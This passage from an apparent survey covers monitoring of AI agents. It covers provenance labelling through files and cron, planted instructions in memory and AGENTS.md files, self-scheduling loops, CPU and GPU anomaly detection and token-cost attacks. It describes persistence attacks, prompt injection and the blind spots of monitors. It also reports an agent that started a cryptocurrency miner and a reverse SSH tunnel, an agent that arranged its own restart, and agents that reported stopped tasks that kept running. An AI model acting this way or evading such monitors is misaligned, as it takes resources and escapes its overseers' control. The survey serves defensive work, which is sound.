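Deng and colleagues tested an attack on OpenClaw in which the agent builds a malicious script piece by piece. The attacker asked the agent for a series of small file writes that together built the script in disguised form, so no single write revealed its purpose. When the attacker asked the agent to run the script, CPU use rose from almost nothing to 100% and the agent's gateway disconnected. A limit on CPU use would have contained the damage here, but it would not have helped if the script had deleted files.

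Deng and colleagues propose treating repeated writes to an executable file, followed by its execution, as a warning sign. A monitor can detect this by recording which files the agent has written. However, a coding agent that writes a test script, corrects it twice and runs it produces the same pattern. Deng and colleagues don't report how often this happens in harmless runs, but it is probably very common for coding agents. The sign is therefore more useful for choosing when to look closely than for blocking execution. The best time to look is just before the script runs, when the monitor can examine the complete file.

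A monitor can also check what the script does as it runs. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules inside the operating system kernel, where they apply to every process the agent starts. Suppose a project forbids committing code before the tests have passed. If the agent has put the commit command in a script it wrote earlier, a filter on tool calls receives only a request to run a script, but ActPlane can still block the commit. It added 1.9% to the running time of agent tasks and up to 8.4% when compiling a kernel. ActPlane can block a harmful action only if someone has written a rule that covers it.

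### Why ancestry and timing fail

*AgentLoupe* gives the example of an agent that writes a script that lets an attacker control the machine remotely, adds an hourly entry for it to the system's schedule, and exits. An hour later, cron, the Linux program that runs scheduled jobs, starts a new process that runs the script and connects to the attacker's server.

AgentSight, the cross-layer recorder described earlier, would not link the new process to the agent. Cron starts the process, and the agent did not start cron, so the process doesn't descend from the agent and AgentSight's filter discards its events. Matching by time would also fail, because the process starts an hour after the agent's request and AgentSight's longest matching window is 500 milliseconds. Extending the window to an hour would match the request with almost everything that happened on the machine in that time. A matching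 file name would be some evidence, but two different files can have the same name.

Two files the agent wrote, the script and the schedule, connect it to the later process. A monitor can follow this connection if it records the provenance of files as well as processes.

### A label that travels with the files

AgentLoupe gives each interaction with the model a label and passes it on to whatever the interaction affects. The steps are:

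1. AgentLoupe reads the agent's traffic with the model at the encryption library. When it recognises a new prompt, it gives the process that sent it a fresh label.
2. Any process that a labelled process starts inherits the label.
3. When a labelled process writes to a file, AgentLoupe attaches the label to the file's inode, the kernel's own record of the file.
4. A process that later opens or runs the file takes on the label, even if the agent did not start it.
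5. When a labelled process uses a network connection, the label passes to the socket, which is the process's end of the connection. A process that receives data through a labelled socket takes on the label too.

Every event in the log carries its label, so an investigator can find what a prompt led to by selecting all the events with the same label. The scheduled job would produce a record like this one, in which the times and the label number are invented:

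| Time | Event | Where label 7 goes |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent sends the request to the model | To the agent's process |
| 14:01 | The agent writes the script and the schedule entry | To both files |
| 14:02 | The agent exits | It stays on the files |
| 15:00 | Cron opens the schedule and starts a process | To cron and the new process |
| 15:00 | The process runs the script and contacts the server | To the connection |

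When the researchers staged this attack with Claude Code, AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the original request. The log had 165 entries from five interactions with the model.

In the second test, one session added an instruction to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, so that agents would run a command whenever they received an ordinary query. The command was harmless in this test. A separate session later opened the file and inherited the file's label. When the user then made an ordinary request, the agent silently ran the command.

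If the second session had kept the old label, all of its later work would have appeared to result from the first session. AgentLoupe avoids this by assigning a new label at each prompt and linking it to the old one. An investigator who notices the odd command can follow the link to the session that wrote the instruction.

These two cases show that the method can work, but *AgentLoupe* does not measure how often labels create false links or miss true ones. The overhead, averaged over five runs, was 4.5% for a task that involved reading a code repository, 8.0% for writing a program and 7.7% for compiling one. With label passing switched off, the figures were 1.7%, 3.1% and −0.1%, so most of the overhead came from passing labels. The negative figure suggests that random variation also affected the results.

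*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar tracker in more runs, but on only one prepared chain of events. An agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated process later read it. The tracker rebuilt the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two storage methods and two machines. This shows the mechanism is dependable on a known path, but the test did not measure its accuracy in varied work.

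Cui and colleagues also note that their file labels may not survive a long delay. The labels exist only in the kernel's memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts or when the kernel discards its record of a file to free space. If an agent writes a script on Monday and the machine restarts on Wednesday, the script will have no label when it runs on Friday. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in the kernel's memory and describes no way to restore them. Cui and colleagues suggest storing labels permanently with the files, though this would be somewhat slower.

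### Provenance graphs and dependency explosion

Security researchers were already tracking provenance in this way to detect intruders who stay in a network for weeks or months. A provenance graph has a node for each process, file and network connection, and an arrow wherever information has passed from one to another. *UNICORN* (Han, Pasquier and colleagues, 2020) argues that short windows of system calls, which Forrest and colleagues used, leave out the history of each event. A provenance graph connects a cause with its effect however much time separates them. UNICORN compresses the graph of a machine's whole history into a fixed-size summary and compares it with summaries from normal operation.

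The main weakness of these graphs is dependency explosion, in which suspicion spreads through shared files until nearly everything is suspect. *HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an attacker who takes over a web server. The server writes to its error log, and someone later displays the log with an ordinary program. The graph connects the attacker to that program because information passed from one to the other, although the program has no part in the attack. If a backup tool then reads the log, every file it writes afterwards may become suspect.

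HOLMES deals with this by estimating how much of a path an attacker could control. For a path *f*, it finds the smallest set of processes, *AC*ₘᵢₙ*(f)*, such that every process on the path either belongs to the set or descends from a member of it. If several paths *f₁, …, fₙ* lead from *N₁* to *N₂*, the path factor is the size of the smallest such set:

*path factor(N₁, N₂) = minᵢ |AC*ₘᵢₙ*(fᵢ)|*

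The path factor is 1 between the web server and a program it starts, because the server is the ancestor of both. It is 2 between the server and the program that displays the log, because the attacker would need a second exploit to control that program. In its tests, HOLMES counted a link as evidence only if the path factor was at most 3.

A stricter limit of 1 would remove the false link through the log, but it would also remove the true link between an agent and its scheduled job. That path also has a factor of 2, because the job descends from cron. Since cron executes what it reads and the other program only displays it, a defender could give more weight to links that lead into schedulers, command interpreters and agents' instruction files. AgentLoupe's published rules don't make this distinction, because opening a file is enough to pass on its label.

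Besides assigning fresh labels, AgentLoupe limits the spread of labels by preventing an older label from replacing a newer one and by blocking labels from other sessions. It still logs each refused transfer as a link. A shared scheduler remains a problem because, under the published rules, cron could keep the agent's label after opening the schedule and pass it to unrelated jobs, such as a nightly backup. Users can make labels expire after a set time, but a one-day expiry would also lose the link between Monday's script and Friday's run.

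HOLMES offers some evidence that graph-based detection can keep false alarms low. It multiplies weighted severity scores for the stages of an attack, so activity that spans several stages scores far higher than a single suspicious step. Across nine staged attacks, the lowest score for an attack was 608 and the highest for harmless activity was 338. Milajerdi and colleagues set the threshold from these same results, but they kept it fixed in a two-week live test, where it caused some false alarms when administrators logged in remotely. A further two weeks of harmless activity produced none. Agents that do administrators' work might cause more false alarms.

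### Instructions that later sessions follow

A stored instruction can cause harm repeatedly. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *After the Attacker Leaves*, using a personal assistant similar to OpenClaw. In 30 of their tasks, the agent read a document or email containing an instruction to add an entry to its heartbeat checklist. The researchers then ran five new sessions in sequence, giving the agent only its usual heartbeat prompt in each.

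| Model | Entries planted (of 30) | Carried out in session 1 | Carried out in session 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23 | 21 |

The models differed greatly in whether they stored the entry, but they usually obeyed it once they had stored it. Xu and colleagues conclude that planted instructions do not lose their effect over time. There may be a slight decline, since the models carried out 55 entries in the first session and 50 in the fifth, but an operator can't rely on these instructions to stop working. In another 36 tasks, the attacker targeted long-term memory instead, and the models followed the planted instructions less reliably. Newer models may also store fewer planted instructions.

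The defences in the study worked mainly by preventing agents from writing the planted text to their files. A general warning in the system prompt cut planted heartbeat entries from 40% of tasks to 3.3% for GLM-5 and from 10% to zero for Claude, but did not help Qwen3. When the researchers told agents they could inspect and edit their stored files, no agent removed a planted entry in any later session. Marking the stored text as untrusted rarely stopped agents from acting on it. A monitor should therefore check changes to memory and instruction files when the agent makes them.

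Some planted instructions produce no suspicious action later. In another case study, Deng and colleagues planted a rule in OpenClaw's memory that made it refuse any request mentioning the programming language C++. A monitor that looked only for harmful effects would not flag the refusal, but one that checked memory writes could catch the rule when it was saved.

An instruction's source is a better guide than its wording to whether it belongs in an agent's instruction file, because commands are common in these files. Zheng and colleagues examined 2,116 statements in the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and found that 64% required, forbade or set conditions on an agent's actions. A rule the user dictated probably belongs in the file, but a rule the agent copied from an incoming email needs review.

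A kernel label is too coarse for this, because one memory file may hold hundreds of entries from different sources. The agent may also rewrite what it stores. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how summarizing an instruction can remove its source and openly malicious wording but keep the part that triggers an action. It proposes storing the source and trust level with each memory. *MemLineage* (2026) also attaches the label to the memory entry, because a label that exists only during a run disappears when the session ends.

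Cai, Wen and colleagues measured the errors of such tracking in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026). Their tool, NeuroTaint, reads an agent's log after the run and saves provenance labels with stored memories. To decide whether an outside text influenced a later action, it compares their meaning. If that is inconclusive, it tests whether the agent would have acted the same way without the text. In 400 scenarios, half of which contained real influence, it found 187 of the 200 true links (93.5%) and reported 16 false ones (8%). Two of the 13 misses involved reuse across sessions or agents. A link is not necessarily harmful, so these figures are not detection and false-positive rates for attacks. NeuroTaint also runs too late to block an action.

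### Loops that trigger themselves

A planted heartbeat entry repeats without further action by the attacker. An agent can also create a loop by scheduling a new session at the end of each one. Every session may be short and look normal, so a monitor that checks each session separately cannot determine how long the loop has been running.

If each session's label pointed to the session that had scheduled it, a monitor could count how many sessions had passed since a person last gave an instruction. The limit on that count should depend on the job, since a daily report might reasonably run for months. *Springdrift* (2026), a system in which the agent manages its own schedule, instead allows 20 autonomous cycles an hour by default and skips any further jobs until the next hour. This limits the rate but not the duration, so a loop could still run 480 times a day indefinitely.

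Stopping a loop requires removing whatever will start the next session. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent arranged for its own process to restart, which was not part of the experiment's design. An operator also should not rely on the agent's list of tasks. Li, Huang and colleagues tested three widely used coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) and found that a task's identifier may refer only to a wrapper around the real process. The agent can then report a task as stopped while the process continues. The operating system's lists of processes and scheduled jobs are more reliable evidence.

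### Jobs that agents have good reason to create

If agents create 200 scheduled jobs a month and one of them is harmful, an alarm for every new job has a precision of 0.5%. Ignoring the jobs would be worse, because each may run many times without anyone watching. A practical compromise is to record every job but raise an alarm only when a job has no record or its record does not match the user's request.

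The harness can create this record if agents have to schedule jobs through it. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test environment for long-running agents, lets an agent list, create, change and delete its own jobs, and add a note explaining the purpose of each. An operator could require the note and also record the user's request, the source of the instruction and an expiry date. Because the agent writes the note, a monitor should check it against the request and the job's contents. Sophos could not tell what Cursor's startup script was for without seeing its contents, which is a reason to save a copy of such a script when the agent creates it.

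Approval should apply to the contents of a job as well as its name. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a harmless script and change it before it runs. If *h* is a fingerprint calculated from the contents of a file *f*, the sequence rule is:

*□ ∀f, h. (scheduled_run(f, h) → ◆ approved(f, h))*

Any edit changes *h*, so the old approval no longer applies. An approved backup script can run every night without raising an alarm, but the rule flags the first run after someone edits it. If the script calls other programs, they need fingerprints too. The same rule can cover startup files, and a team can review changes to instruction files the way it reviews changes to code.

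An operator can also take scheduling away from the agent. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes a system in which a supervisor program decides when to start each agent and what work to give it. The developers chose this design because agents that maintained their own loops sometimes stopped silently. It also makes monitoring easier, since any job that an agent creates for itself is then an exception that should trigger an alarm. However, an agent then needs the supervisor's help to set a reminder or a follow-up.

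Where agents do need to schedule their own work, the jobs can run with fewer privileges. *Channel Fracture* (2026) describes how Hermes, another agent system, runs scheduled jobs in separate sessions without access to memory, and can deny them dangerous operations. Without memory access, a scheduled job can't plant instructions there, but it also can't save what it learns for legitimate reasons. An operator could let jobs that need to save information propose changes to memory, and hold those changes for review.

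## Detecting abnormal CPU and memory use

Some harmful runs put an abnormal load on the machine even when each command looks ordinary. For example, the script that OpenClaw assembled in the staged attack pushed CPU use to 100%. Operating systems already measure CPU and memory use, so a monitor can collect these figures with little overhead. They are useful only if the defender knows how much CPU and memory a benign agent uses.

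### What honest agents use

The most detailed measurements come from Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*. They ran Claude Code on tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of real software problems, with no limit on CPU or memory. They ran 111 tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, for a total of 144 runs. Each run had its own container, an isolated environment on the machine. The researchers recorded the container's CPU and memory use every second and logged the time of each tool call.

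| Measure | Result |
|---|---:|
| Memory early in a run | About 185 MB |
| Peak memory, lightest to heaviest task | 197 MB to 4 GB |
| Highest ratio of peak to average memory | 15.4 |
| Length of a burst | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Largest change in memory within one second | 2.9 GB |
| Average CPU use with Haiku, as a share of one core | 13.2% |
| Average CPU use with GLM, as a share of one core | 7.6% |

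The harness uses a stable 185 MB of memory. Most of the variation comes from the programs that tool calls start, and it depends on the command rather than the tool. Memory use by shell commands peaked at an average of 4 GB in a task on pydicom, a medical imaging library, but 291 MB in a task on a video streaming tool. Git operations added an average of 13.5 MB, while the heaviest 5% of Haiku's test runs added at least 518 MB.

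An agent's past resource use poorly predicts what it will use on its next run. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. The number of exchanges with the model had almost no correlation with peak memory. CPU and memory use often moved in opposite directions, with an average correlation of −0.39, so an alert that requires both to rise together would miss many bursts.

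The baseline also depends on the harness. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes a lightweight sandbox that uses about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at its peak, which is close to what Claude Code uses before any heavy work.

A second set of measurements shows the same alternation between idleness and bursts. Park, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, collected readings from about 100 agent sandboxes on a commercial platform during an eight-hour working day. They also ran two agent harnesses in a laboratory and took readings every second. There, the CPU was idle more than 80% of the time overall, but less than 20% of the time during tool calls.

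### What a one-minute average hides

The most extreme burst in the AgentCgroup data came from the pydicom task. Memory rose from a base of 230 MB to 4,060 MB and fell back within seconds, so the average for the run was only 264 MB. If the burst lasted two seconds at its full height, a monitor that averaged memory over one minute would record:

*(2 × 4,060 + 58 × 230) / 60 ≈ 358 MB*

A program that held an extra 128 MB for the whole minute would produce the same figure. A monitor that took a single reading each minute would have only a one in 30 chance of catching the burst. The commercial platform's readings were one minute apart, so they could have missed most bursts of this length.

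Sampling every second detects most of the short spikes that sampling every minute misses, but it produces 60 times as much data. To collect less data, the kernel can track peak memory use during each tool call, and the monitor can read the peak when the call ends.

### Which readings deserve an alarm

Zheng et al. and Park et al. measured agents doing ordinary work to learn how to share machines among them efficiently. The detection rules below are inferences from those measurements, and neither group tested the rules on harmful runs.

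A fixed memory limit is a poor way to detect abnormal use. A limit high enough for the heaviest task would let the lightest use 20 times the memory it needs without triggering an alarm, but a limit low enough to detect unusual use in the lightest task would stop legitimate work in the heaviest. An alarm for sudden changes would also go off during legitimate work. Memory changed by more than 100 MB in 1.7% to 3.8% of one-second intervals, so an alarm at that threshold would go off roughly 10 to 23 times in a ten-minute run.

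Long CPU or GPU load while no tool call is running is a stronger sign. During that time the agent is usually waiting for its model, and its tools should have nothing to do. A monitor could measure this with a one-minute score:

*x = (1/60) Σ c(s) · n(s)*

The sum covers the last 60 seconds. For each second *s*, *c(s)* is the CPU use of all the agent's processes except the harness, and *n(s)* is 1 if no tool call is running and 0 otherwise. A program that occupies one core for the whole minute scores 100%. A two-second burst at 175% of a core, about the peak in the AgentCgroup runs, scores under 6%. Averaging again hides short bursts, but here that prevents false alarms.

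The load must be sustained because short bursts outside tool calls are common. With Haiku, 98.5% of memory bursts above 300 MB occurred during tool calls, but with GLM only 67.3% did. For CPU bursts, the shares were 55.3% with Haiku and 30.2% with GLM. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low figure for GLM to the model itself, which ran on the same machine and used the CPU between calls. But they also write that when GLM ran on a local GPU, tool calls accounted for nearly all the CPU load. Whatever the cause, a monitor should measure the harness and any local model separately from the programs the agent starts.

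Agents also have good reasons to leave programs running, such as a web server they are testing. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often this happens. Its system shuts down an idle sandbox only if every process from the last action has ended and nothing later depends on one. In live runs on software tasks, 93.4% of the gaps between actions met all the system's conditions, so at most 6.6% of gaps had leftover processes. On scientific data tasks, every gap met the conditions. An alarm for each leftover process might therefore be tolerable for some work, and an alarm only for busy ones should be rarer. Both results come from one simple harness, and others may leave more programs running.

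Memory use between tool calls is weaker evidence than CPU use, because programs and caches can hold memory while doing nothing. In one run recorded by Zhang and colleagues, memory use briefly rose by 469 MB, then stayed at about 150 MB while the agent waited for its model to respond.

The rule also misses harm that occurs during a tool call. Detecting that harm requires an estimate of the resources the call should use. As one starting point, *PeakBench* (2026) profiles each tool's CPU, memory, GPU, network and disk use over three different inputs. Such a profile suits a tool with one narrow purpose, but it would be of little use for a shell, whose peak memory varied 13.7-fold with the command in the AgentCgroup data.

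Zhang and colleagues instead predict memory use from the text of the action and the earlier steps of the run. Their model identified 82.9% of the actions that used more than 1,024 MiB, and 77.3% of its predictions of heavy use were correct. That share fell to 52.0% when the model had only the type of action. When it had only the previous action's memory use, it identified 48.8% of heavy actions. The history of the run therefore helps, as it did for sequence rules, but only in combination with the action itself.

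The predictor was built to schedule work, not to detect attacks. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever an action was unexpectedly heavy would flag about one in six legitimate heavy actions. Such an alarm could still be useful as one sign among several.

### Limits on groups of processes

Linux can measure and restrict a set of processes together through a control group, or cgroup. The groups form a tree, and a limit on one group also covers the groups below it. A new process normally joins its parent's group, so a tool that starts 50 others remains under the same limit. For memory and emergencies, the main controls are:

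| Control | What the kernel does | Consequence for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Soft memory limit | Slows the group's processes and tries to free memory | Work continues, sometimes very slowly |
| Hard memory limit | Kills processes if it cannot free enough memory | The tool call fails, or the whole agent stops |
| Freeze | Pauses every process in the group | Work can resume from the same point |
| Kill | Ends every process in the group, including new ones | Anything held only in memory disappears |

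Operators usually set one limit for a whole container, so the same limit applies to the harness and its tools, and to a Git command and a test suite. A hard limit set at peak use wastes over 90% of the reserved memory, according to Zheng and colleagues, while one set at average use kills legitimate work during bursts. A limit that suits the start of a run may also be too low later, because repeated test runs left up to 502 MB of memory unreleased.

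AgentCgroup, which extends the AgentSight recorder, gives each tool call its own control group inside the agent's. A small wrapper around the shell:

1. creates a new group when the agent runs a command
2. moves the command's process into it
3. records the peak memory and duration
4. removes the group when the command ends

The recorded peak captures a two-second burst without sampling. The group also shows which call caused the load, and the monitor should watch any process that remains in the group after the call returns. But the wrapper covers only commands that go through the shell. A scheduled job and everything it starts belong to the scheduler's group, so the monitor also needs readings for the whole machine.

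Before a call, the agent can declare whether it expects high or low memory use, and the wrapper sets a matching soft limit. If the call fails for lack of memory, the wrapper reports the peak use and suggests a smaller job. A compromised agent could declare anything, so a security monitor should compare the declaration with the measured use.

### Two tests of the same limit

Zheng and colleagues have published only a preliminary evaluation of AgentCgroup. They replayed the memory use of three recorded runs at 50 times normal speed, giving one run high priority and the other two low priority with a soft limit of 400 MB each. Together, the three runs needed about 1,233 MB at their peaks.

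With 1,100 MB of memory available and without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of the low-priority processes. AgentCgroup let all three processes finish by delaying the low-priority ones 239 times, and the high-priority run took 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, it cut the 95th-percentile latency of the high-priority run's memory requests by 29%, from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

The test used no live agents and did not examine whether agents declare their needs accurately or respond sensibly to the feedback. The limit also had little to restrict, because the low-priority runs peaked at 406 MB, only 6 MB above it.

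A later comparison by Zhang and colleagues found that the same limit can greatly slow heavier work. On a virtual machine with 8 GiB of memory, a batch of scientific tasks took 293.4 minutes under their AgentCgroup configuration, against 43.4 minutes with no control and 7.9 minutes under their own system. Tasks that they had classified in advance as light had a soft limit of 400 MB. When such a task loaded a large dataset, the kernel repeatedly removed data from memory and had to read it back from disk, which slowed the task almost to a stop without making it fail.

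A competing system's developers made this comparison. They describe AgentCgroup as classifying whole tasks in advance, but AgentCgroup is designed to set limits for each tool call and adjust them. The result is therefore better evidence against fixed limits than against per-call limits. It also shows that applying a soft limit after a suspicious reading can do harm, since an honest agent may lose hours of work.

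### What stopping an agent costs

Killing an ordinary web service is cheap because another copy can take over. For an agent, Zheng and colleagues describe three costs:

- The container and harness have to start again, which accounted for 31% to 48% of the total task time in their runs.
- The agent loses its context, meaning the conversation and intermediate results on which its next step depends.
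- A new run may follow a different path, so it may not reach the solution the first one was approaching.

Whether killing a container destroys the agent's conversation depends on where the harness keeps it. In the AgentCgroup runs, the harness was inside the container, so killing the container destroyed the conversation. TenonAgent keeps the conversation outside the sandbox and saves the agent's files before shutting the sandbox down. With this arrangement, an operator can stop the tools without losing the agent's progress.

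*TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) saves a checkpoint of selected sandboxes before a tool call, shuts some down if the machine becomes overloaded, and repeats the call later from the checkpoint. This works for a legitimate call made when the machine was overloaded. After a security alarm, someone should examine the call before the system repeats it.

Slowing an agent down can also mislead it. If an agent is measuring how fast a program runs, a monitor that halves its CPU makes the program look slow, and the agent may then try to fix code that had nothing wrong with it. Li and colleagues avoid this by delaying the model's reply before the tool call starts, which looks the same to the agent as a slow model.

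Freezing has an advantage when the alarm may be false, because it stops CPU use while preserving the context and the evidence in memory. It does not free that memory, so it cannot by itself fix a machine that has run out of memory.

### Mining on the training servers

*Let It Flow* (December 2025), an Alibaba paper about building an agent model called ROME, describes a real case of unauthorised resource use. During training, agents practised tasks on Alibaba's cloud servers. Early one morning, the cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from those servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital money through large amounts of calculation.

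The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs. The researchers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with system measurements and the agents' training records. The unusual traffic consistently occurred during episodes in which an agent was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions responsible.

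According to the paper, an agent used GPUs intended for training to mine cryptocurrency. In another incident, an agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Such a tunnel gives an outside computer access to the network, but the connection starts from inside, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop it. Neither action was requested in the task prompts. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that the team responded by tightening the restrictions on the model and changing its training.

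The cause of the mining remains disputed. In *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter quotes a later statement attributed to Alibaba, which describes a model that was supposed to investigate abnormal CPU use on a server and decided to simulate a miner to "construct a suspicious process scenario". If this is the same incident, the mining had some connection with the task, although nobody had asked for it. Another commenter points out that the paper is unclear about whether the model responsible was ROME or another model that was producing its training examples. These doubts matter more for understanding the model's motives than for detection, since under either explanation an agent started a miner that its operators did not want.

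Attackers also deliberately use agents for mining. The security company Symantec set up a decoy AI service and captured the instructions for an attack agent, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). The instructions were to break into systems and install miners, working for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. The decoy did not carry them out, so the case provides no measurements of CPU or GPU use.

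The ROME case also shows a limit of the rule about load outside tool calls. The suspicious traffic coincided with periods of tool use, so some of the mining may have happened during a call. GPU load alone might not have stood out either, because GPUs on training servers are supposed to be busy. The network traffic distinguished the mining from the expected work.

### Reading the GPU

On a machine where agents have no reason to use the GPU, sustained GPU load would be a clearer warning, but reported utilisation can be misleading. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) recorded 20 hardware measurements ten times a second while a GPU ran a stand-in for a miner. Reported utilisation was zero, but the processor's clock averaged 2,422 MHz and the memory clock stayed at 9,000 MHz. A monitor should therefore compare utilisation with clock speeds and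 power use.

Research on checking how AI companies use their chips shows that such measurements can separate broad kinds of work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used built-in readings from nine types of GPU to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Average accuracy was 95.2% on attempts at disguise that were not in the classifier's training data.

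*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured the current that a GPU draws and fitted a model only to permitted work. The resulting monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals in which the GPU was doing prohibited training, but its reliability depended critically on the baseline. When the baseline left out idle periods, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of them, which an operator would notice immediately. When the baseline secretly included training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work, so an operator might never discover the error.

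These results may not carry over to agents. The permitted activities in Kimpson's test were idling and answering model queries, while an agent may start almost any program. On Alibaba's servers, the monitor would also have had to distinguish mining from training, which neither study tested.

### One clock for every record

The Alibaba team found the cause by placing three kinds of record on the same timeline. Firewall alerts showed suspicious traffic but not which agent was responsible, system measurements showed server activity, and training records showed tool calls. The alerts repeatedly coincided with tool use across several runs, so chance was an unlikely explanation.

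Resource, network and action records need a shared clock. The firewall is usually a separate machine, and its clock can drift unless the operator synchronises it with the others. Shell commands in the AgentCgroup runs took four to six seconds on average, so if the firewall's clock were ten seconds off, an investigator could easily blame the wrong call. The records should also use the same time zone and state how precise their timestamps are.

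When many agents share a server, timestamps alone are not enough to link a burst of CPU or memory use to the agent that caused it. Aries, the measurement system that Park and colleagues built, passes an identifier for the run and the event from the model to the harness and the tools. It then puts the events in order and aligns them with timestamped CPU and memory readings. The researchers had no such synchronised records from the commercial platform, so they could see that CPU and memory use were uneven but had to repeat the work in a laboratory to connect the bursts with tool calls. A security team with only the platform's records would have had the same difficulty after an alarm.

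### How little anyone has measured

The studies of agents' CPU and memory use come from research on scheduling, which tries to fit more agents onto a machine. AgentCgroup, TenonAgent, Aries and TideSand report how fast agents work or how much CPU or memory they use, but none reports a detection rate or a false-positive rate for harmful runs. Deng and colleagues propose looking for suspicious CPU and memory patterns, but they don't report these rates either.

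There is also little security research on detecting abnormal CPU and memory use. Only three papers in the review by Hossain and colleagues were about the security of code execution, and the review included 3.9 times as many papers on attacks as on defences.

A proper test would need harmless and harmful runs on the same machines, with readings every second and a record of each tool call. The AgentCgroup recordings could supply some of the harmless runs but should not supply all of them, because they cover only one harness and one kind of work. A threshold that suits short software tasks could raise constant alarms for an agent that analyses large datasets.

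## Detecting runaway loops and token costs

An agent can run up a large bill while its own machine is almost idle, because the model runs on the provider's servers. Providers charge by the token, with separate prices for the input tokens the model reads and the output tokens it writes. To catch this kind of resource exhaustion, a monitor has to count tokens and compare the count with what the agent has achieved.

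### Why cost grows faster than the number of steps

The harness usually resends the whole history with every model call, so the operator pays for an old tool result again at each later call. A 2,000-token result that stays in the history for 30 more calls adds 30 × 2,000 = 60,000 input tokens to the bill, before any discount.

If every call adds another result, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the input over *N* calls as

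*N · P + T · N(N − 1) / 2*

where *P* is the length of the starting prompt and *T* the length of each result. With a 5,000-token prompt and 2,000-token results, 30 calls use 1.02 million input tokens and 60 calls use 3.84 million. Doubling the calls nearly quadruples the input.

Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored in a cache. At the Mistral prices that Zhang and colleagues used, a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, so the 60,000 tokens would cost as much as 6,000 new ones if they all came from the cache. In their tests, caching halved the cost of sessions on Mistral but saved only 0.9% on Groq, where just 2% of the input came from the cache.

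A harness can also shorten the history by deleting or summarising old results. In the same study, on tasks that didn't depend on old results, keeping them all in full cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising them. On tasks that did, agents with summaries succeeded in 10 or 11 of 12 cases, depending on the provider, while agents with deleted results succeeded in only two of 12. A monitor therefore can't treat all of the repeated cost as waste, because some of it pays for information the agent needs.

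### Accidental loops

Many runaway bills involve no attacker. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed overruns, collected from public bug reports on 21 agent projects between 2023 and 2026. One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Another lost $235 in four days as Claude Code repeatedly compacted its conversation history, a problem found in several reports.

Khan also sorted by cause a wider set of 110 entries, which includes missing safeguards and feature requests. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 entries, although two raters agreed only moderately on the grouping. The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched for projects and reports that mentioned them. No safeguard in the catalogue stopped an overrun before a user had paid, but this means little because successful safeguards rarely lead to bug reports.

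Some of these loops are visible in an agent's code before anyone runs it. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks for loops with no effective limit. In one project, the code added each exchange to the history and called the model again until a response contained no web search request, with nothing else to end the loop. Across 6,549 repositories, the program reported 74 possible faults, and manual review confirmed 68 (91.9%) in 47 projects. The code doesn't reveal loops in which an agent merely fails to make progress, so Hou and colleagues excluded these, which have to be detected from a trace.

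### Loops that someone induces

A malicious tool or skill can also lead an agent into needless work. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports increases of up to 658 times in output tokens per query, measured in a simulator. The largest increase was from an unusually low 87 tokens to an average of 57,255. The smallest across six models and two benchmarks was about 66 times.

The agents usually finished their tasks. With one model, 96.2% of attacked runs were both much longer and correct, while 98.1% of ordinary runs were correct. An operator who checked only the answers would have noticed almost nothing. Monitors for unsafe content flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs, because the harm was the extra cost.

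Increases in a real deployment were smaller. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious skill on OpenClaw with three commercial models and found that it raised input tokens to between 2.7 and 16.4 times the usual number. In the worst case, the estimated price of a request rose from about 2 cents to 29 cents. The model generated only 1,273 tokens in that run but processed 218,697 input tokens, most of them from the cache, so a limit on output would have missed nearly all of the increase. In another configuration, the agent spent about a dollar and didn't return the expected answer.

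Zhang and colleagues measured the cost in dollars per session. Of 69 attacked sessions with a known price, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive harmless session cost $0.025, but there were only nine of those. Sums this small matter mainly when an agent handles thousands of requests, or when they use up a budget the real task needed.

### Why counting repeats fails

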